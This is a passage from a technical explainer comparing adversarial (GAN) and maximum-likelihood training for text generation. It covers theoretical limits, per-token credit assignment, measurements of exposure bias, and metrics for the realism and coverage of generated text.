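The earlier caption model writes nonsense 30% of the time and otherwise produces captions in the right proportions, so a distinguisher that recognises nonsense has an advantage of 0.30. Incorporating this distinguisher into the model cuts the share of nonsense to 24% and lowers forward KL from 0.357 to 0.276. This is a reduction of 0.081, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 0.045. The same distinguisher now has an advantage of 0.24, and a second round cuts nonsense to 20% and forward KL to 0.223.

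The converse also holds. If some model $q'$ has a lower loss than $q$ on the training sample, then the logarithm of $q/q'$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, distinguishes $q$'s text from the sample. Its average over $q$'s text is a KL divergence before rescaling, so it cannot be negative, and its average over the sample is minus the gap in loss. The advantage is therefore at least

$$\frac{\text{gap in loss}}{2\log C}$$

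where $C$ is the largest factor by which the two models' probabilities for any text differ.

That denominator hides a difference between the objectives. For the other caption model, which had almost dropped type C, the best possible distinguisher has an advantage of 0.19. If the model cuts type C from 1% of its captions to 0.1%, forward KL doubles, but the best advantage rises only to 0.199. Both measures are zero only for a perfect model, but far from that point they can rank errors differently.

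### From whole texts to next tokens

The new model needs the constant $Z$, a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute for sentences of ordinary length. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid the sum by distinguishing one token at a time. At each position in the training data, the model samples a next token after the real prefix, and they use a distinguisher $g$ to tell it from the token that really came next. If $g$ has an average advantage of $b$, they reweight each next-token probability by $e^{-bg}$ and normalise over the vocabulary alone. The loss on a text of $N$ tokens then falls by at least $Nb^2/2$.

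Repeating this gives an algorithm that obtains a distinguisher, incorporates it into the model, and stops when the latest one has an advantage below some threshold $\varepsilon$. The per-token loss starts at a finite value, cannot go below zero, and falls by at least $\varepsilon^2/2$ each round, so the number of rounds is limited. With a starting loss of 3 and a threshold of 0.1, there are at most 600 rounds. The finished model would have to run up to 600 distinguishers for every token it generates, so in practice it is better to train a larger model by maximum likelihood from the start.

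The published version of *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* includes a small test with the text GAN of Yu and colleagues, on texts of up to 20 tokens with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Incorporating the trained discriminator into the generator lowered the loss by at least the predicted amount. This confirms that a text GAN's discriminator contains information that the generator has not used, but it is weaker evidence that maximum-likelihood training alone would have found the same improvement.

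### Where the equivalence stops

The argument needs distinguishers and models of similar power. For text, this condition is stronger than it looks, because checking a text can be much easier than writing it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A modest program can check an answer by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is intractable for large enough numbers. Adversarial training doesn't remove this obstacle for a generator of the same design, so a discriminator of the same size can detect errors that the generator can't fix.

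The sample $S$ also matters. A distinguisher that has memorised the training captions, giving 0 to each of them and 1 to everything else, has an advantage close to 1. Incorporating it into the model lowers the training loss by moving probability onto those captions, which is ordinary overfitting. The theorem does not prevent this, and neither does a discriminator trained on too few real texts.

The results also don't describe how training reaches the optimum. Two objectives with the same best model can still produce quite different models after a limited amount of training. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that GANs are often hard to train to convergence, which favours maximum likelihood. But in the published version they warn that higher likelihood does not always mean better samples, and say they do not claim either method is better everywhere.

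The most serious gap for text is that the efficient version tests only the next token after human-written text. It therefore leaves out exposure bias, the errors that arise when a model continues its own output. The whole-text version of the proof covers exposure bias, but it requires a sum that is impossible to compute.

Cao and Vempala partly close this gap. Their distinguishers read a real prefix and the next $k$ tokens together. Their proof uses recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. They prove that a distinguisher with an advantage of $\varepsilon$ can be built into such a network to make a slightly larger one whose loss per token is lower by at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$. Suppose a developer trains a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then trains a slightly larger one and finds a smaller improvement than that. Then no such distinguisher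 can exist, because the larger network could have used it to reach a lower loss. The loss can fall by this much only a limited number of times as networks grow, so if the developer picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range, trying two sizes is enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

This does not require training a discriminator. The network's size grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on document length, but its running time can grow exponentially with $k$ because the folded-in network goes through every possible continuation. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

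Another bound from the same paper limits how much errors can add up. If a model's loss is $\delta$ per token above the best possible, a distinguisher that reads $k$ tokens has an advantage of at most $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$. With $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.07 for one token, 0.22 for ten and 0.5 for fifty. At 200 tokens it reaches 1, which rules nothing out. Actual models may do much better than the bound, so it doesn't show how much harm exposure bias does in practice.

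### What examples alone cannot teach

Some difficulties would remain even if training always reached the optimum, with unlimited data and a network of any size. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a way to study them, called language generation in the limit. A language here is an infinite set of valid strings. The generator has a numbered list of candidate languages and knows that one of them, $K$, is the true one. An adversary reveals the strings of $K$ one by one, in any order, until every string has eventually appeared. After each string, the generator must output a new one. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to $K$.

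Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every such list, but the definition of success is lenient. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* that if $K$ is the set of positive integers, a generator that writes only powers of 10 succeeds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm tends to avoid mistakes by restricting its output to ever smaller parts of $K$, and they asked whether this loss of variety was necessary.

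In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the adversary with random samples from a distribution over $K$. A generator has breadth if it can produce every string of $K$ that it has not yet seen, which corresponds to a finite forward KL. It has validity if it produces nothing outside $K$, which corresponds to a finite reverse KL. They showed that for most interesting lists of languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve both, however many samples it gets. Validity alone is easier, since the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of samples.

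An example in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows why. The strings are integers. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upwards (0, −1, −2 and so on).

1. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, as if the language started at 0. A generator that would succeed on that language has to reach a point at which it would produce at most finitely many negative numbers.
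2. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on upwards, as if the language started at −1. At some point the generator has to give up all but finitely many of the numbers below −1.
3. The adversary reveals −2, and the process repeats without end.

The complete sequence contains every integer, so the true language is the one with all of them. Yet however long the game has lasted, there is a later step at which the generator leaves out infinitely many valid strings. If it stopped leaving them out, it would fail on one of the smaller languages, because finite evidence never rules those languages out. A randomised generator has the same problem.

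Dana Angluin found the relevant condition in 1980, while studying when a learner can identify a language from examples. Each language on the list needs a finite set of its strings, called a tell-tale, that no smaller language on the list fully contains. The language of all integers has no tell-tale in the example, because any finite set of integers also fits a language that starts low enough. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, proved that validity with complete breadth is possible exactly when the list meets Angluin's condition, whatever the generator. Letting the generator miss finitely many strings weakens the condition, but even the regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones, fail the weaker version.

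The result extends to scores such as perplexity, a rescaled form of the maximum-likelihood loss. Without Angluin's condition, no method can guarantee that the generator ends up with strictly better perplexity on the true language than on every other candidate. Switching to an adversarial objective would not help, because the proof covers any procedure that turns examples into a generator.

These theorems are about the worst case and about which strings a model can produce at all. A softmax gives every string some probability, so in this sense an ordinary language model has complete breadth but no validity. The theorems don't estimate how much nonsense a given model will produce or how many captions it will miss. Later work therefore measures breadth as a fraction instead of treating it as all-or-nothing.

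Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced this measure in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They rank the strings of $K$ by importance and ask what share of the top $n$ the generator produces before the adversary reveals them, as $n$ grows. Their first algorithm guaranteed one eighth. They later raised this to one half, the best possible for a deterministic generator because an adversary who takes turns with it can claim every other string first. Cai and colleagues showed that a randomised generator can reach $1-1/e$, about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) reports that if the adversary shows only part of the language, the guarantee is half of the share it shows.

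A valid generator can always cover a good share of a language overall, but it may have to leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) measures breadth in every long stretch of the language, not only from the top of the ranking. This measure is closer to mode collapse, where a model covers most subjects and neglects one. For some lists of languages, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty.

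In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026), Kleinberg and Wei worked out the best achievable local coverage for each language, which can be any fraction from zero to one half. When the strings lie along a line, one generator achieves the best value for every candidate language. Language models represent texts as points in a space of many dimensions, and in two or more dimensions such a generator may not exist. A generator that is best if one language is the true one may then have to do worse if another is, so the designer has to choose which languages to favour.

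Allowing some invalid output does not always increase the breadth a model can achieve. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a list of languages for which the achievable breadth stays the same no matter how much invalid output is allowed.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that with negative examples, meaning strings marked as outside the language, validity and complete breadth become compatible for every countable list. They regard this as an argument for human feedback in post-training. A text GAN does not supply such examples, because the "generated" label on half of its discriminator's inputs records only where a text came from, not whether it is valid. The discriminator learns what people write from the same real examples as the generator, so the pair still learns from positive examples alone, and the limits apply to it. Tests that a bug fix has to pass, like those in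 the system of Damani and colleagues, do add information about what is valid, as does a person who marks a caption as nonsense.

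## How a discriminator gives feedback on text outside the references

Examples alone limit what any generator can learn, but a discriminator uses the examples differently from MLE. It scores sentences that appear in no dataset. Suppose a generator has had some MLE training on captions, and the photo again shows a dog with a frisbee. One round of adversarial training then has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The generator draws a caption token by token from its own probabilities. This time it writes "A dog beaches a frisbee".
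2. **Score.** The discriminator gives a low probability that this caption is real.
3. **Assign credit.** The training program turns the score into a credit $Q_t$ for each token $x_t$.
4. **Update.** The policy gradient raises the probability of tokens with above-average credit, in the contexts where the generator wrote them, and lowers the rest:

$$\sum_{t}(Q_t-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

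Here $b$ is the baseline. The discriminator gives a caption about beaching a frisbee a low score because of what it has learned about other captions, so nobody has to write such a caption or mark one as wrong.

### Dividing the credit among the words

The simplest scheme gives every token the score of the whole sentence. If the discriminator gives the caption 0.1 and the generator's captions for this photo average 0.4, each of the five words gets −0.3, so "dog" is penalised as much as "beaches". Over many samples, good captions containing "dog" offset this penalty, but each update is noisy. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. A chatbot answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", where the human answer was "I am John". A single score penalises "I", although both answers start with it.

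Yu and colleagues wanted a separate credit for each token in their system, SeqGAN, but their discriminator could only judge complete sentences. Their solution was to let the generator finish each partial sentence $N$ times at random and to average the scores of the results:

$$Q_t=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(x_1,\dots,x_t,\text{completion}_n\big)$$

The last token needs no completion, so its credit is the score of the finished sentence. The whole algorithm runs as follows:

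1. Train the generator by MLE.
2. Sample sentences from it and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Sample a sentence, compute $Q_t$ for every token and update the generator. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Sample as many new sentences as there are real ones and train the discriminator on both for several passes.
5. Return to step 3 until the results stop improving.

With invented scores, the caption gets these credits:

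| Word | One score for the caption, minus the average | Average score of completions | Change from the previous word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| dog | −0.30 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| beaches | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| a | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| frisbee | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Once the caption contains "beaches", every completion scores badly, so the average drops at that word and stays low. The harmless words after it therefore get low credit too. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, avoid this by training another network to predict the expected credit for a partial sentence and subtracting its prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the result is the last column, where nearly all the penalty goes to "beaches". The column still adds up to −0.30, the caption's score minus the average.

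Completions take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used five per partial sentence, so a reply of 20 tokens required generating 100 full replies. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, and they had to spread the work over eight. Tuan and Lee found that completions made training on film dialogue about five times slower.

Li and colleagues also tried training the discriminator to score partial sentences directly. Because the early words of a reply recur in all of its partial versions, training on every version led to overfitting, so they used one randomly chosen version of each reply. Training was much faster than with completions, but the discriminator was less accurate, and completions worked better when there was time for them.

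De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also scored every token in ScratchGAN, their text GAN without MLE pretraining. Its discriminator reads a sentence one token at a time and, after each, estimates the probability that the text so far is real. The reward for token $t$ and its credit are

$$r_t=2D(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-1,\qquad R_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}r_s$$

The reward runs from −1 to 1. The credit is a discounted sum, in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rewards of later tokens count. The best settings were 0.23 on a corpus of news sentences and 0.79 on Wikipedia text. If the discriminator's estimate is 0.5 for the first two words and 0.1 from "beaches" onwards, the credits are:

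| Word | Reward | Credit with γ = 0.23 | Credit with γ = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.05 | −1.21 |
| dog | 0 | −0.24 | −1.53 |
| beaches | −0.8 | −1.03 | −1.93 |
| a | −0.8 | −0.98 | −1.43 |
| frisbee | −0.8 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

"Beaches" gets the largest penalty in both cases. The low factor barely affects "dog", while the high one penalizes it for a mistake that came after it. A high factor helps when a word looks fine but leads to a bad ending. ScratchGAN gave good results with factors across the range from 0 to 1, so the choice may not matter much.

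Tuan and Lee's own system, StepGAN, scores a sentence by averaging the discriminator's scores for its tokens, and uses each token's score as its credit. They justify this by proving that, over the generator's sentences, the average sentence score equals the average of the ideal token credits. The proof determines only the total credit, since many ways of dividing a score among the tokens have the same average. Better evidence comes from their experiment tracking how much each word's score varied during training, as a sign of which words decide whether a reply looks real. For the question "what's your name?", the scores that varied most were those of "john" in "i'm john" and "sorry" in "i'm sorry". Under the scheme that scores partial replies directly, the variation was concentrated in the last few words, whatever they were.

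It is less clear whether finer credit produces a better generator. Tuan and Lee tested the schemes on a task with several correct answers, in which the model picks a digit from a list and states how many digits come before and after it. The model's most probable answer was correct 87.1% of the time after MLE, 88.0% after adversarial training with one score per answer, 88.6% with completions and 90.9% with StepGAN. Giving more weight to the early tokens raised StepGAN to 93.0%. All of these models could produce about the same share of the possible correct answers.

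The credit schemes ranked differently on ordinary sentences. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) asked people to rate sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. Generators trained with one score per sentence received 3.49, those with a score at every token 3.27, and those with scored completions 2.78, compared with 3.37 for a model trained only by MLE. The best settings they found used very low learning rates for the generator, which kept it close to its MLE starting point and left the credit scheme little room to help.

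### Can a learned reward go beyond the data?

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues argued for learning from off-reference text by comparing the MLE and discriminator rewards. MLE amounts to a policy gradient with the density ratio $p/q$ as its reward. If $p$ covers only the recorded captions, this reward is zero for every other caption, so "By the sea, a dog snatches a frisbee from the air" gets the same reward as nonsense. A discriminator is a neural network that can generalise, so it may give the seaside caption a high score because it resembles captions for other photos. They therefore proposed that a learned reward is smoother than the MLE reward and remains meaningful where there are no data. The generator also produces new kinds of sentences as it improves and gets feedback on them, whereas an MLE model is trained only on the dataset.

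The experiments did not test this hypothesis separately from the rest of the system. It also understates MLE, which generalises from one photo to another too. The argument works only if the discriminator's generalisation adds something to the generator's. It might, because judging a finished sentence can be easier than writing one, and because the discriminator is trained on the mistakes that the generator actually makes.

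A discriminator that has memorised its training set scores all other captions near zero, good or bad, so it gives no useful feedback on them. If the generator can already reproduce some training captions, the discriminator rewards it for copying them. Otherwise, the generator's captions all score about the same and it learns almost nothing.

ScratchGAN ran into this problem on small corpora. Its discriminator quickly overfitted on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. The researchers thought stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its data, would probably fix this, but they moved to larger corpora instead. Discriminators that read sentences in both directions also tended to overfit and gave less useful feedback.

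On the larger news corpus, ScratchGAN's sentences shared fewer runs of five or more words with the training data than the MLE model's sentences did, and fewer even than unseen real sentences did. This rules out large-scale copying but doesn't show that the sentences were good. Ungrammatical text also shares few long runs with real text, and some of ScratchGAN's sentences were ungrammatical.

A discriminator can also fail by learning too little. When Yu and colleagues updated SeqGAN's generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

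### Starting from random text

The discriminator soon recognises every sentence from a randomly initialised generator as fake, and a reward that is equally low for every sentence gives the generator no direction for improvement. Semeniuta and colleagues found that, without MLE pretraining, most text GANs that sample discrete words barely did better than random.

Pretraining doesn't completely remove the danger. When Li and colleagues trained a pretrained chatbot only on the discriminator's scores, its perplexity rose sharply within hours. They traced the failure to chance setbacks, in which a few bad updates make the generator worse and the discriminator can then easily reject everything it writes. The rewards then show that its replies are bad without showing what a good one looks like, and the generator is very unlikely to find one by random sampling. Their remedy was to follow each adversarial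 update with an ordinary MLE update on a human reply, which gave the generator an example of a good reply.

Scoring every token helps a generator learn from a random start. A random 20-word sentence is almost certainly nonsense, but its first word may well be one that starts real sentences, and ScratchGAN can reward that word on its own. The generator can then learn plausible openings before it learns whole sentences. But token scores were not enough by themselves. On a measure that compares the meanings of sentences, an earlier design with token scores and no pretraining ended up more than five times as far from real news text as ScratchGAN, which also used larger batches and a regularised discriminator.

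### How much harm exposure bias does

The other argument for adversarial training is that it avoids exposure bias. How much this helps depends on whether an MLE model's errors compound as it continues its own text.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, errors compound, and a 500-token text is free of errors only 0.7% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the independence assumption, because a model reads its earlier output as it writes and error rates sometimes fall later in a text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, assumes that later tokens never undo an early error. That assumption fits a wrong digit in a phone number better than a clumsy phrase, from which the text can recover in the next sentence.

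In theory, whether results get worse with length depends on whether the model can represent the data. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied systems that imitate an expert's sequence of actions, which include next-token predictors. They proved that if the model can represent the expert and shares its parameters across steps, the results of training with the logarithmic loss need not get worse as sequences get longer. The results of their small language generation experiments largely agreed with this, though less clearly than those of their tests on simulated robots and video games.

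Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when the model can't represent the data. They measured the mismatch by the Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2$$

For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average falls short of real text by at most $D_H$. With $n$ training texts and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes the true one, MLE achieves $D_H^2\le 2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Text length does not appear in this bound. If $\Pi$ does not include the true model, MLE may select a candidate whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the length in tokens, even when the best candidate's is $\varepsilon^2$. Every objective that sums per-token losses has a worst case like this, including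 those that train on the model's own prefixes.

A method that avoids this growth exists, but it requires a min-max optimisation, as a GAN does, and Rohatgi and colleagues regard it as computationally impractical. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple family of models no efficient algorithm can do much better than MLE's order of growth. The theory therefore leaves open whether adversarial training would help.

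### Measuring exposure bias directly

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia text by MLE and had it write 20 words after either a real prefix or one it had generated. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of real prefixes should be much better, and the gap should widen as prefixes get longer.

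With prefixes of 20 to 60 words, real prefixes improved the scores for quality and variety by about 1% at most. Prefixes of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered BLEU by 6% to 10%, so the test could detect damage. The loss shrank as the model wrote more words after the shuffled prefix, which the researchers called self-recovery.

These scores don't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so He and colleagues ran a second test with a known true distribution. They treated the 16-layer network as the source of real text, trained a 4-layer network on its samples and compared the two networks' probabilities for the next word. The mismatch was 0% to 3% larger after the small network's own prefixes than after real ones, with no upward trend. It was nearly 90% larger after shuffled prefixes.

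Human raters also found little difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of real prefixes 3.74, 3.37 and 3.61 at prefix lengths of 20, 40 and 60 words, and continuations of the model's own prefixes 3.72, 3.33 and 3.59. The gap in how well continuations fit their context was larger, at about 3%, perhaps partly because it is harder to fit a prefix that is itself slightly incoherent.

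Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They compared the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a copy trained further on Wikipedia text, which stood in for the true distribution. At each position they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, once after real prefixes and once after prefixes GPT-2 had generated, and summed each set of results over texts of up to 512 tokens. If errors did not compound, the two totals would be equal.

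The total after GPT-2's own prefixes was larger, and it grew almost with the square of the length. The excess depended on how the model chose its words:

| Way of choosing words | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable word | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

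Human text had 3% repeated runs. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. A developer who looks only at perplexity could therefore miss the problem.

In these tests, compounding multiplied the error by 1.25 to 1.7, which is less than "near-quadratic" suggests. In the worst case, it could multiply the error by the length of the text, so several hundred times. The figures for choosing the most probable word and for beam search also partly reflect the decoding method, since both produce text unlike typical samples from the model's own distribution. Sampling at temperature 1 is the fairest test of MLE training, and there the excess error was 39%. That figure depends on the stand-in for the true distribution, which is a language model trained on real text and may predict poorly after strange prefixes.

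Length may explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues found that the percentage of excess error grew roughly in proportion to length. If sampling adds 39% excess error over 460 tokens, it would add about 5% over the first 60, the range He and colleagues mostly tested. That is still more than the 0% to 3% they measured, and the two studies used different models and measures of mismatch.

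Distillation allows a cleaner measurement of exposure bias, because the teacher model's probabilities are by definition the right ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports this measurement for a small student model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens. The accumulated error was larger on the student's own prefixes than on real ones, and the gap widened with length. This confirms that exposure bias exists in a recent model, but not that errors compound, since a constant extra error per token would also widen the accumulated gap.

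He et al. also checked whether adversarial training removes exposure bias. ScratchGAN's next-word probabilities were mostly closer to the true ones after its own prefixes than after real ones, the reverse of the pattern for MLE. RankGAN, a text GAN that starts from an MLE model, still did slightly better after real prefixes, though its gap was smaller than MLE's. Adversarial training can thus reduce or remove exposure bias, as its supporters expected, but this is little evidence of quality, because a model that drew every word at random, ignoring the words before it, would have no exposure bias either.

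## How coverage and realism are measured

Researchers need more than one score to judge a text generator. A model that only repeats one good sentence looks realistic to a reader who judges each sentence separately. Even random words get a perfect score on Self-BLEU, a common measure of variety, as Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*.

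Human ratings are the usual standard for realism, but they are little help in measuring coverage. Researchers normally show raters one sample at a time, or two side by side, so a rater cannot tell whether the model keeps repeating the same sentence. In the terms Semeniuta and colleagues use, ratings of single samples measure precision, the share of the output that is good, but not recall, the share of the real variety that the model can produce.

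Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, compared several sentence generators trained on news summaries. Of these, raters scored a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random list of numbers into a sentence, highest for fluency, at 3.46 out of 5. A language model trained by MLE scored 2.69, and real sentences scored 4.42. But the autoencoder's sentences were more predictable than real ones to a separate language model trained on real news, with a loss of 65.5 against 75.4. Cífka and colleagues took this as a clear sign of mode collapse.

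### Six common measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What it captures | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against a corpus | Overlap between generated and real text in runs of up to four or five words | Realism over short spans | Higher |
| Self-BLEU | The same, with the model's other texts in place of real text | Variety of wording | Lower |
| Language-model score | Loss of a language model trained on real text when it reads generated text | Realism | Lower |
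| Reverse language-model score | Loss on real text of a new language model trained on generated text | Coverage, and realism too | Lower |
| Fréchet distance | Distance between real and generated texts after a network has turned them into vectors | Both, mixed together | Lower |
| Perplexity | The generator's own loss per token on held-out real text, exponentiated | Coverage | Lower |

Older papers use the names of the two language-model scores inconsistently. Cífka and colleagues use "reverse" for the loss on generated text, while Semeniuta and colleagues use it for the loss on real text. The table follows Semeniuta and colleagues.

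Cífka and colleagues brought the Fréchet distance to text from image generation. A pretrained network converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The method then treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compares the real cloud ($r$) with the generated one ($g$):

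$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term grows if the generated sentences are, on average, about different things than the real ones, and the second grows if they are more bunched together or more spread out. A large distance doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

Perplexity is the only one of the six measures that uses the generator's probabilities. It rises with forward KL, and both penalise nonsense only indirectly. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues object that perplexity favours MLE models, which are trained to minimise it. This is a good reason not to use it to measure realism, but a weaker objection to using it to measure coverage, because a high perplexity means that the model gives little probability to things people write, however it was trained.

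### Tests on deliberately damaged text

Semeniuta and colleagues tested several measures on sets of real sentences that they had damaged in known ways. To imitate mode collapse, they drew sentences from only some of the topics in a labeled collection and compared them with a reference set that covered every topic. To imitate poor writing, they deleted words at random or swapped their positions.

| Damage | BLEU | Fréchet distance | Reverse language-model score |
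|---|---|---|---|
| Topics removed | Missed it | Rose sharply | Rose |
| Words deleted | Changed little | Rose sharply under heavy deletion | Rose |
| Words swapped | Changed more than Fréchet distance | Changed less than BLEU | Rose |

Self-BLEU also did not detect the removal of topics, probably because it measures repeated phrasing, and sentences on a single topic can still use different words. The Fréchet distance was not very sensitive to swapped words, probably because the embedding network keeps only the strongest signal from anywhere in the sentence and so loses much of the word order. When topics were removed, the Fréchet distance gave similar results with two other embedding networks.

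The reverse language-model score did best, but it requires training a new language model for every generator, which takes too much compute for routine tuning. None of these measures detects copying, so a model that memorised its training set and output random examples from it would score perfectly on all of them.

BLEU has done worst in later checks. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on news. Such a model chooses each word by looking only at the previous four. Its BLEU-5 was 20.67, against 20.73 for the training data, yet one of its sentences begins "The bridge opens fire Dallas". Its Self-BLEU-5 was 19.73, also against 20.73, so by this measure its output was slightly more varied than real news. Scores this close to those of real news are almost inevitable, since BLEU-5 checks runs of up to five words and the model assembles its text from such runs.

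BLEU can also overrate poor sentences. Caccia and colleagues tuned the temperature of an MLE model until its BLEU matched that of the training data, and its sentences were sometimes grammatical but made little sense. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real text. Semeniuta and colleagues found two models with nearly equal BLEU-4 scores (0.197 and 0.204) but average human ratings of 1.4 and 3.37 out of 5.

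The alternatives also have faults. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that language-model scores depend on the scoring network and may favour generators trained in the same way. They also found that the Fréchet distance is somewhat worse for sentences much shorter or longer than average, so they compared only models whose sentence lengths matched the data. The problem is more serious on longer texts. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured GPT-2 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Such texts tend to wander off topic as they get longer, but the Fréchet distance improved with length.

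### Comparing curves instead of points

If model A has the better language-model score and model B the better reverse language-model score, A's sentences are more realistic and B's are more varied, but the four scores don't determine which model is better. This situation is common with adversarial training, which tends to make a generator's output more predictable. A text GAN may therefore gain realism and lose variety, just as an MLE model does at a lower temperature.

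Caccia and colleagues proposed the temperature sweep to settle such cases. They sample from each model at many temperatures, compute both scores each time, and plot one curve per model. If B is more realistic than A at the temperature where the two are equally varied, B is better at that level of variety. If this holds along the whole curve, B is better throughout. If the curves cross, one model is better for realistic output and the other for varied output. The area under each curve summarizes it as a single number.

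Caccia and colleagues did not raise the temperature of their MLE model, because minimising forward KL does not make a model less varied than the data. They stopped lowering it when a language model trained on the samples predicted real text no better than one that only counts how often each word occurs.

The temperature sweep is biased because temperature acts on the probability of each word, not of the whole sentence. Suppose a model starts 60% of its sentences with "The", followed by one of two equally likely endings, and 40% with "Yesterday", which has only one ending. The three sentences have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. Applied to whole sentences, it makes 53% of them (0.18/0.34) start with "The". Applied word by word, it makes 69% (0.36/0.52) start with "The". At temperatures near zero, the word-by-word version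 almost always starts with "The", although the most probable sentence starts with "Yesterday". Caccia and colleagues note that the samples are therefore too predictable at the beginning of sentences.

Caccia and colleagues tried two methods less biased than changing the temperature. One generates many sentences and keeps only those whose probability under the model is above a threshold. The other, stochastic beam search, keeps the few most probable partial sentences at every step. Both gave a slightly better trade-off between realism and variety. But the first becomes exponentially slower as the threshold rises, and the second allows only coarse adjustments because the number of partial sentences must be a whole number. They kept temperature for comparing models and recommended the other methods to people who only want the best samples.

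The sweep has returned in 2026 for diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and fill in a text over several passes. Researchers usually judge these by generative perplexity, the perplexity of their output under a reference model such as GPT-2 Large. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show why this is unreliable. With $q$ as the generator, $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference model and $H(q)$ as the generator's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, all per token:

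$$\text{generative perplexity}=\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})+H(q)\big)$$

If the entropy falls by 0.3 and the divergence stays the same, the perplexity improves by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, but the generator is no closer to real text. Small changes in temperature completely reversed the ranking of three diffusion models, though all the entropies looked reasonable. Pynadath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole curves, or comparing models at the same entropy. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) takes the second approach and sets each method's temperature so that its entropy is as close as possible to the 5.44 of real web text.

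In practice, these studies replace $H(q)$ with unigram entropy, which depends only on how often each word occurs within a generated text. Pynadath and colleagues list this among their assumptions and defend it as a reasonable approximation. But a model that wrote the same well-worded article every time would have normal unigram entropy and low perplexity, so the curve would not show its mode collapse.

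### MAUVE, and separate scores for precision and recall

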